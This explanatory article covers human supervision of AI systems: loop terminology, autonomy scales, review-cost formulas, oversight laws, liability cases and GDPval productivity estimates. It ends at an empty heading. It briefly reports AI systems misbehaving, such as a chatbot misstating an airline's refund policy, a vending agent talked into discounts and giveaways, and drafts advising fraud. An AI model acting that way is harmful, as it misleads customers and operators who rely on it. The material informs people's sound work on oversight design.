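# Human supervision of early AI systems, and whether they can later run without it

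## What does it mean for an AI system to depend on people?

Human supervision of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person watches the system or checks its output, and can correct or stop it. Engineers developed much of the vocabulary of supervision in the 1970s, for remote-controlled arms on undersea vehicles, and later writers adapted it to cars, weapons and software. Supervision now concerns far more employers, because AI systems drive taxis, write code and answer customers. At first, people are usually close by to approve what the system does, correct it, or help when it gets stuck. These are different jobs, so an employer may be able to drop one and still need another.

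### One refund request, five arrangements

A customer asks an airline for a refund, and an AI agent handles the request. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. This one reads the message, looks up the booking, compares it with the airline's policy, drafts a reply and issues the payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, lists refund approval among the jobs that suit agents, because it involves judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The airline can run the same agent in at least five ways.

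Suppose an employee reads every draft, and nothing reaches the customer until the employee clicks "approve". This employee is a human in the loop, a person who must approve or complete each action or output before it takes effect. The employee can stop any bad refund they spot, but the airline pays for their time on easy requests as well as hard ones. According to AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing company, sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. This is a case of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AWS recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk actions. To identify these, OpenAI's manual suggests rating each of the agent's tools low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change records, whether anyone can undo the change,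 what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A $40 refund might then go out without review, while a $4,000 refund waits for a person to approve it.

In another arrangement, the system sends every reply itself while the employee watches on a screen and can press a button to take over the conversation. This is called having a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts without waiting for approval while a person monitors it and can step in. The employee therefore has to notice a mistake and act before the money leaves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that stepping in takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. An employee who could see the replies clearly but had no button would lack that control.

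The airline could instead have the agent send the employee only the cases it cannot settle, such as when a booking is missing from the database or the agent's confidence score for its answer falls below a threshold the airline has set. Engineers call this deferral. The employee does not see the cases the agent handles itself.

In another arrangement, no person takes part in the conversations as they happen, and an auditor reads a sample of old ones once a month. The audit comes too late to help the customers in the sample, but it can expose a pattern, such as wrong answers about one type of ticket, which the airline then fixes for later customers. Gaube and colleagues call such work on aggregate data "systemic" oversight, and contrast it with real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides a single output before it does harm.

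Last, nobody looks at all. Something close to this happened at Air Canada in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy allowed no claims after travel. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline had to pay $650.88 in damages. The decision mentions no employee who checked the chatbot's reply. Moffatt did phone a member of staff the same day, to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the question of late claims came up. An Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading in February 2023, after Moffatt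 had sent in a screenshot. In effect the customer did the checking. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the software may have been much simpler than a current agent.)

An AI system operates unsupervised when no one watches or checks each case. The airline's agent therefore runs unsupervised if the airline only answers the agent's questions, only audits a sample of its cases, or does neither.

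### Supervision, support and the word "autonomous"

The employee who approves or monitors the agent's replies provides supervision. The employee who steps in only when the agent sends a question provides support. Under supervision, the person has to notice the problem, and may miss it when tired, rushed or too trusting. Support depends on the system detecting its own problems, so it fails when the system gives a wrong answer without flagging any uncertainty. Staff on call could not have helped Moffatt unless the chatbot had flagged its own answer.

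Gaube and colleagues describe two forms of oversight. In "handover", a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In "error detection", a person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. They rank error detection as more demanding than handover, and "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, as more demanding still. Grouping handover and error detection together makes sense for designing safeguards, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a system can run without people, because a system can stop needing error detection and still need handovers for years.

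The word "autonomous" blurs this difference. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report on robotic weapons, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision, so the refund agent that asks for help counts as autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which includes answering the agent's questions. The same agent is therefore not fully autonomous under this second definition.

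Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only monitor. Two documents describe the fourth level, the approver, differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve, so the approver's role is support. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels, but its approver gives a green light in specified risky situations and so supervises the agent's riskiest actions. An airline that bought a "level 4" refund agent would not know from the label whether it needed staff to support the agent or to supervise it.

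ACT's *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report*, on uncrewed boats, grades a vessel's autonomy separately from its level of supervision, which may be "attended", "monitored" or "independent". In attended operation, people watch the boat continuously and are ready to act. The operator chooses the level of supervision based on the waters, the boat's autonomy and how much risk the operator will accept. The same boat could therefore need a vigilant crew ashore in a busy harbour and much less supervision on the open sea.

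Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before every action, while a weak one can run by itself on a simple, narrow job. The presence of a supervisor is therefore poor evidence of how capable a system is. The supervisor may be there because of a legal duty, caution, or a product decision that nobody has revisited.

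"Human in the loop" is used just as loosely in everyday language. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), on American defence policy, finds that the phrase generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement", which could cover almost anything. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found three meanings among technology companies in 2025: people give the AI its instructions, people take over at key moments such as entering payment details, or people review the finished work. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, list human in the loop as one of three approaches to oversight and define it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". Being able to intervene is a weaker requirement than having to approve, and the employee with the takeover button would arguably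 fit the definition.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which decision is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, describes a pilot who identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires a missile, which then finds and intercepts the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to fire but not for the guidance. Similarly, a manager who approves a refund policy once a year is in the loop for the policy but not for individual answers, which matter more to a customer who has been given a wrong one. Human supervision can also be nominal. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

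### Two older scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A computer could run such an arm for short stretches while an operator monitored it and occasionally took over or reprogrammed it. Their ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer can divide a decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it narrows them, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, which is a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, which is one form of human on the loop. From level 7 the computer acts first. It must report afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level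 9. At level 10 it ignores the person. Later researchers refined the scale because a machine may gather information without help and still leave the choice of action to a person. The scale also has no level for a computer that works unwatched and then stops to request help, a gap that matters for the present question.

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, according to SAE's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the person in the driver's seat is driving and "must constantly supervise", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the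 wheel. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the person need not watch but must take over when the car requests it. At Level 4 the car still drives itself only in limited conditions but never requires anyone to take over. According to an earlier SAE summary table, *Automated Driving* (2014), a Level 4 system copes even if a person fails to respond properly to a request to intervene.

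In SAE's chart, supervision ends between Levels 2 and 3, and the need for a standby driver ends between Levels 3 and 4. The chart covers only the person in the driver's seat, but a robotaxi with that seat empty may still rely on remote staff to respond when it gets stuck. The levels also describe the role the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person actually does, so SAE still counts someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on as the driver.

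### Measuring dependence

Five terms make it possible to compare one arrangement with another.

- The supervision ratio is the number of systems or tasks that one person supervises or supports at a time. An employee who watches four chat queues has a ratio of four queues to one person.
- The intervention rate is how often a person steps in, per mile, task, session or hour. An employee who takes over three conversations in every hundred has a rate of 3 per 100 conversations.
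- Review cost is the human time or money that goes into checking an output, whether or not the output proves acceptable. Ninety seconds spent reading a perfect draft is still review cost.
- An escaped error is an AI error that passes human review and takes effect, as when an employee approves a refund on a non-refundable ticket and the money goes out.
- The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system may run: for instance, refunds under $200, on domestic tickets, in English.

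Dependence itself is a matter of degree, and the simplest measure of it is human time per unit of work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, take this approach. They treat automation as a continuum and estimate how much human work time an AI system displaces at each level of accuracy. Most of that continuum is partial automation, a lasting division of one task between an AI system and a person. (SAE uses the same words for its Level 2, where the driver must watch the whole time.)

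To illustrate the measure, suppose the airline receives 1,000 refund requests and an employee without AI needs six minutes for each, or 100 hours in all.

| Arrangement | What the employee does | Human hours | Minutes per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of each reply | Spends 1.5 minutes on each of 1,000 drafts | 25 | 1.5 |
| Monitoring | Watches one queue that clears 100 requests an hour | 10 | 0.6 |
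| Help on request | Spends 6 minutes on each of 80 cases | 8 | 0.48 |
| Later audit | Spends 3 minutes on each of 50 old cases | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Nobody looks | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the employee could watch two such queues at once, monitoring would take 5 hours instead of 10, which is less than help on request takes. The figure for help on request is also too low, because it leaves out the time staff spend waiting for questions. An airline that promises quick answers day and night needs someone on shift for all 168 hours of the week, whether the agent sends 80 questions or two. Pooling many agents behind one support desk spreads that waiting time across them, which is why the supervision ratio affects the cost so much.

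The table does not cover mistakes, so a low figure for human time may mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking. The last row takes the least human time and is the closest to Moffatt's case.

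## Why do AI systems start out under human supervision?

Companies that deploy a new AI system usually expect to need people to supervise it at first, but they disagree about how long. When Axios canvassed technology leaders in 2025, many promised that humans would always be in the loop, as such leaders tend to do when the public worries about lost jobs or dangerous mistakes.

People who want humans to supervise AI systems give different reasons. George Lee, who co-heads a research institute at Goldman Sachs, said the bank uses human checkers because the technology is "probabilistic", meaning its answers are likely but never certain to be right. Fay Kallel, a vice president at Intuit Mailchimp, said that people keep an AI system's decisions in line with human judgment and ethics. Lee's reason gets weaker as error rates fall, but Kallel's may not, since someone who believes that people ought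 to make certain decisions can still believe it after the machine becomes more accurate. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, took this position in a statement on the California Senate website, writing that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician".

Others expect the need for human supervision to end, or at least to shrink. Axios suggested that the promise could be "just a placeholder" as the gap between human and machine intelligence narrows. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, questioned the assumption that people are the safer choice, since "not all humans are trustworthy". *AI Autonomy or Human Dependency* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) takes a middle view, describing an ideal mature system in which the AI decides more than 80% of cases alone and people handle the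 few that are risky or new.

Many of the people who say AI will always need human supervision have a stake in the answer. The executives sell AI to employers whose staff fear replacement, and the medical association represents doctors. Their reasons may still be good, but how long supervision lasts will depend on its purpose. Four causes account for most supervision, and better AI would remove only some of them.

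### Errors that cost more than checks

The first cause is that some mistakes cost much more than it costs to look for them. A check is worth making when

error probability × loss per error × share of errors the reviewer catches > review cost.

Suppose a company's AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs $5. If an error costs $100, a review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $100 = $1.60, which is less than the review costs. If an error costs $10,000, the same review prevents an average loss of $160, so it is worth paying for.

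| Average per case | Error costs $100 | Error costs $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss with no check | $2.00 | $200 |
| Loss the check prevents | $1.60 | $160 |
| Loss from escaped errors | $0.40 | $40 |
| Review cost plus escaped errors | $5.40 | $45 |

The break-even loss is $312.50. If the system improves until it gets only 0.1% of cases wrong, the break-even rises to $6,250, and checks on everything cheaper stop paying for themselves. Checks on the $10,000 cases remain worthwhile until the error rate falls below one in 1,600. A company that follows the rule will therefore stop checking small cases first and may go on checking the largest ones for years. (The 80% is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse. The $5 also leaves out the cost of redoing bad work.)

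Mairittha and colleagues give a cost formula that adds up computing, human work and review but leaves out the harm caused by errors. Under this formula, reviewing nothing is always cheapest, so the formula cannot be used to decide when a review is worth doing.

A new system's error rate is also unknown. If an airline thinks its refund agent gets between 0.5% and 10% of cases wrong, checking a $100 refund prevents between $0.40 and $8 of loss on average, and the airline cannot tell whether the check is worth its $5 cost. It can find out by checking the first thousand cases for $5,000. This is a good reason to supervise even a system that later proves excellent, but it applies mainly at the start.

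The error rate can also change once the public starts using the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Paying $5 to check the sale of each can of drink would not be worthwhile, but the error rate depended on the customers, who could talk the agent into bad deals, so a rate measured in one office was a poor guide to the rate in another. Today's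 models are more capable than those of 2025, but a company that tests only with friendly users can still underestimate the error rate.

Checks also take time, and sometimes there is no time for them. At a Brookings event in 2024, Axios reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should not be used to intercept incoming missiles. An error could be terrible in either case, but a person can deliberate over a launch, while waiting for someone to approve an interception may let the missile land.

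### Corrections that improve the system

An employee who rewrites a bad draft also produces a record of the customer's message, the wrong answer and the right one. Engineers can train the model on that record or change its instructions. Companies already use human judgment this way before launch. People label training data, and OpenAI has people score its models' answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Supervision after launch adds examples from real customers.

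This can justify a check that fails the first rule. In the $100 example, each check costs $3.40 more than it saves. The reviewer finds an error in 1.6% of cases, so to break even, a correction would have to be worth about $212 on top of the loss it prevents. That is plausible early on, when one correction might prevent the same mistake in thousands of later cases. After reviewers have fixed the same mistake fifty times, another example adds very little, so this reason for supervision tends to weaken as the system is used.

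It takes longer to see all the rare kinds of cases than the common ones. Suppose one refund request in 2,000 comes from the relatives of a passenger who has died. An airline that receives 1,000 requests a month would get one about every two months, and a test on 300 old requests would have about an 86% chance of including none. Mairittha and colleagues list such unfamiliar cases among the jobs they would keep for people even in a mature system.

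If staff see only the cases that an AI agent refers to them, engineers learn from their corrections where the agent is unsure, but not where it is confident and wrong. An airline that stops supervising its agent would have to find those errors by auditing a sample of the unflagged cases or waiting for customers to complain.

A company can collect some of this information before it lets the system act. Mairittha and colleagues propose a "shadow" test, in which the AI and a person decide the same cases separately and the person does not see the AI's answer. They treat every disagreement as a case that needs a human. This is cautious but crude, because the person is sometimes wrong, and when both make the same mistake, the test counts it as a success.

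### Laws that require a person

Some employers must supervise their AI systems by law. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 14* of the Act, published online by the European Commission, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse an output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

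Article 14 requires human oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, could be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

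None of these duties applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which the European standards bodies had failed to deliver by deadlines in April and August 2025. Until December 2027, an employer in the EU who supervises a high-risk system may be preparing for Article 14 but is not yet bound by it.

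Many AI agents may never come under the article. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or serves one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. The airline's refund agent would probably fall outside these categories. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems that companies build to run largely without people.

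California already has a narrower rule. Health insurers there review whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and many use software to do so. Under Senate Bill 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*.

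The cost of errors helps explain why a legislature would impose such a rule. Suppose a wrongful denial costs the insurer $100 in extra paperwork and the patient $10,000 in lost treatment. With the figures used earlier, a $5 check saves the insurer $1.60, so the insurer would skip it. Including the patient's loss, the check saves more than $160. A legal duty makes the insurer pay for a check that mainly benefits the patient.

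More such duties take effect in California on 1 January 2027, according to *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, an October 2026 note by the law firm Reed Smith. One law requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps so that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use AI advice. Another requires large businesses to give customers access to human service agents, though this is closer to customer support than to supervision.

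A law can require human oversight without giving the overseer enough time to do it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests, and told them that university regulations required a human to check it. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was designed to gather ideas for better screens, not to measure how many errors people catch. Still, a hurried employer could easily create the same conditions and claim that a human reviews the system's work.

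### Someone to answer for the harm

People who suffer harm want someone to answer for it, and software cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Under California's insurance statute, when an insurer tells a doctor in writing that it has refused a treatment, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A named person can also lead customers to trust a system they would otherwise avoid, even before anyone knows how much that person contributes to its accuracy.

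Companies also have a less respectable reason to keep a human nearby, which is that the human can take the blame when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several well-known accidents with automated systems, along with the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, according to a summary by EPIC, an association for ethnographers in industry. This can happen by accident or by design. An earlier discussion of Elish's work at the University of Miami School of Law uses the phrase "human in the loop" as an assurance that human judgment can always overrule the machine. If that assurance is false, the person is held responsible for a system they cannot control.

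Under the rule for checks, a reviewer who catches nothing wastes $5 because they prevent no loss. But a company might still pay for that reviewer if it expected a court or the public to blame the reviewer instead of the company.

*Benavides v. Tesla* tests whether that expectation is sound. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, a Chinese news report from ifeng,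 2026). In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

The verdict fits Elish's idea only in part. The jury left most of the responsibility with the driver, as the idea would predict, but his presence did not protect Tesla from about $243 million in damages. McGee is also an imperfect example of someone with little control over the machine. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the problem, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. McGee had a brake pedal and could have watched the road. He failed mainly because he stopped supervising, although a system that drives well most of the time arguably makes people more likely to stop.

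An airline's refund reviewer who gets 15 seconds per draft and cannot open the booking record could reject a draft but would seldom know when to. Blaming the reviewer for a bad refund would be unfair and would not help the airline find the fault. The airline would also remain liable if it removed the reviewer, as Air Canada found in the Moffatt case.

### Workers behind "automatic" services

Some companies keep a person for appearances, while others have hidden their workers and sold a service as automatic when people do much of the job. Mairittha and colleagues call this second practice "Human-Instead-of-AI". They argue that a product sold as AI is really a human service if the AI makes less than half of the decisions alone. In one unnamed product they describe, the AI made 38% of decisions alone, and human time accounted for over 90% of the resources spent on decisions. They chose the 50%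 threshold themselves and their evidence is a single case, but the measure is simple and a buyer could ask for it.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers take and Amazon charges them after they leave. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that workers, many of them in India, had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, while Amazon's internal target was no more than 50. Amazon called this inaccurate and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. The AI's share of sales handled without human review would be about 0.3 by the reported figure and well above 0.5 by Amazon's description.

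Even if the reported figure is right, it does not show that the shops were a sham. A new system needs many corrections, and people can supply them by labelling video. The target of 50 reviews per 1,000 also suggests that Amazon meant the human share to fall. Human work per sale falls during a launch stage, as the company uses that work to reduce the need for it, but stays about the same if the business depends on cheap labour and keeps quiet about it.

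Mairittha and colleagues report that human work of this sort fell in the successor to their unnamed product. The AI's share was only 0.45 after early attempts but reached 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. Their procedure would block the launch of a system that misses its target, or require the company to market it as human-powered.

Whether a company hides its human workers is separate from whether it relies on them less over time. A company that openly keeps them for good is practicing ordinary partial automation. One that hides them for six months until the software can do the work misleads early customers and investors, even if the product later works as advertised. The airline can measure the trend in human minutes per refund. If staff spend 1.5 minutes on each request in the first month and 0.3 minutes a year later, the airline has been through a launch stage. If they still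 spend 1.5 minutes and the website still promises instant automatic refunds, the airline is selling its employees' work as software.

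## When is a supervised system cheaper than a person working alone?

A check can be worth its cost even when the whole arrangement is slower than having a person do the job by hand. An employer who gives a task to a supervised AI system pays for the draft, for the review, and for the work that follows when a draft fails. Suppose the system makes one attempt, a person reviews it, and that person does the job from scratch if the draft is not good enough. The average time per task is then

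T = t(model) + t(review) + (1 − w) × t(human)

- t(model) is the time the system takes to produce a draft.
- t(review) is the time a person takes to decide whether the draft is usable.
- t(human) is the time a person takes to do the whole job without AI.
- w is the share of drafts that are good enough to use.

Review time counts in full however good the system is, and only the last term shrinks as w rises.

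An airline employee might need six minutes to process a refund by hand, but only 1.5 minutes to read a draft that an agent wrote in 0.1 minutes. If 90% of drafts are usable and the employee redoes the rest by hand, the average refund takes 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.2 minutes. If only 20% are usable, the average is 6.4 minutes, and the airline would do better to switch the agent off because working by hand is faster.

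Setting T equal to t(human) gives the break-even share of usable drafts, which is the time needed to produce and check a draft divided by the time the job takes by hand. A supervised system saves time when its share of usable drafts is higher than this. For the refunds, the break-even share is 1.6 ÷ 6, or about 27%. The same rule works for money if each time is replaced by its cost.

### GDPval and the ceiling set by review

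Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put real numbers into this formula in *GDPval*. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for professional work on a computer. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

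For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human expert's. The work was unlabeled, although quirks of style sometimes revealed which was the AI's. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 39%.

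The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average. Graders took 109 minutes to assess a task they had not seen before, which Patwardhan and colleagues use as the review time. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, so a draft took about 4.5 minutes. That gives

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

and a speed-up of 404 ÷ 360, or 1.12. The average cost falls from $361 to about $307. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval spoke of work "roughly 100x faster", according to Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a critique of claims about the time AI saves. That figure covers only the minutes in which the model is running.

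| Model | Win rate against experts | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

With GPT-5's drafting time, the break-even win rate is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is well below that, so an expert who followed this procedure with GPT-4o would have taken longer than working without AI.

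In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. That takes 1/w drafts on average, so the expected time for GPT-5 is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or about 291 minutes. This calculation assumes that every draft has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, retrying helps much less, because the expert keeps reviewing drafts that are very unlikely to be good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues instead expect retries to go better than the calculation assumes, because people improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. They did not test either possibility.

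If every draft were usable, the last term would disappear and the speed-up would be 404 ÷ 113.5, or 3.56. A faster model barely raises this ceiling, while faster review raises it a lot:

| Change to the GPT-5 figures | Speed-up at w = 0.39 | Speed-up at w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.12 | 3.56 |
| Drafts appear instantly | 1.14 | 3.71 |
| Review takes half as long | 1.32 | 6.85 |

Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole.

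The 109 minutes is the least reliable number in the calculation because the graders were ranking finished products, which is a different job from approving one. A manager who knows the project might need less time, and an accountant who traces every figure back to its source might need more.

The formula also leaves out the time spent writing instructions. GDPval's requests came with full background, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. If an expert spent 30 minutes writing instructions, the ceiling would drop from 3.56 to about 2.8.

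Another omission favours the human, because the 404 minutes includes no review of the person's work, though many employers have someone review an employee's work. If all human work, including the redone tasks, also needed 109 minutes of review, the comparison would be 513 minutes against 426, and GPT-5's speed-up would rise to 1.20.

Whether a supervised system saves money depends on who does the reviewing. Patwardhan and colleagues priced the expert's time and the reviewer's time at the same median wages, which puts the break-even win rate at about 24%. If the reviewer costs twice as much per hour as the person who would otherwise do the work, the break-even rate doubles to about 48%. This is roughly the situation of a law firm where partners check AI drafts of work that junior lawyers used to do.

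### Newer scores

Win rates have risen quickly since GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons and worked at more than 11 times their speed. At that speed, drafting a 404-minute task takes at most 37 minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, but gave no drafting time, so the table below uses both earlier drafting times. It keeps the 404 and 109 minutes throughout.

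| Model | w | Minutes per draft | T in minutes | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.39 | 4.5 | 360 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.709 | 37 | 264 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5.5, fast drafts | 0.849 | 4.5 | 175 | 2.32 |
| GPT-5.5, slow drafts | 0.849 | 37 | 207 | 1.95 |

On these figures GPT-5.5 would roughly double an expert's speed. Review would take up about 62% of the total time with fast drafts, compared with 30% for GPT-5, so further improvements in the model have less and less time left to save. (The 37 minutes matters less than it seems, since the expert can do something else while the model works.)

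These results depend on whether ties count as usable. The newer scores include ties, and GPT-5's 39% probably does too, because OpenAI later reported 38.8% for wins and ties combined and 35.5% for clear wins. An employer would normally accept a tie. If ties counted as failures, GPT-5.2's rate would drop to 49.8% and its speed-up to 1.16.

A looser standard has an even larger effect. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's. These experts rated only about 29% of the drafts bad or catastrophic. They judged most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human's version, and preferred some to the human's. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts count as failures, GPT-5's w rises to about 0.82 and its speed-up to about 2.2. An employer who accepted weaker but adequate work in 2025 could therefore have saved about as much time as one who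 insists on expert quality from GPT-5.5.

More recent releases are harder to use in the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports results on a variant of GDPval as Elo ratings, which rank the models against one another but don't show how often a draft is good enough to use.

The choice of tasks also matters. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on the multi-hour banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests much harder work, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and its best model scored 12%. If only 12% of drafts were usable, and the times were the same as in GDPval, supervised AI would take about 16% longer than an expert alone.

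### Repairs and missed errors

Lijo argues that studies of AI at work tend to count the time AI saves but leave out the time spent fixing its mistakes. Lijo's title comes from Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.

Lijo's first objection to the GDPval calculation would make AI look better. The formula assumes the expert throws away a failed draft and starts again, but someone who finds one wrong total in a good spreadsheet will usually correct it. If a repair took an hour on average, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 2.7. Lijo lets the repair time range from zero to a full redo rather than estimating it, so he can only place the speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56. The true figure is probably well above 1.12, because GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, which is often quick to fix.

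Lijo's other objection weakens the case for AI. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that review is perfect, but reviewers miss things. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more efficient if only time is measured, but has left both errors for someone else to find.

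Lijo calculates a "break-even defect cost" by dividing the minutes saved per task, after review and repairs, by the number of extra errors that escape per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, the result is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using only if the average escaped error later takes up less than ten hours of people's time in total.

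Some errors are too serious to measure in lost time. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts (nearly 2% of all its drafts) catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of such mistakes.

### Studies that timed people at work

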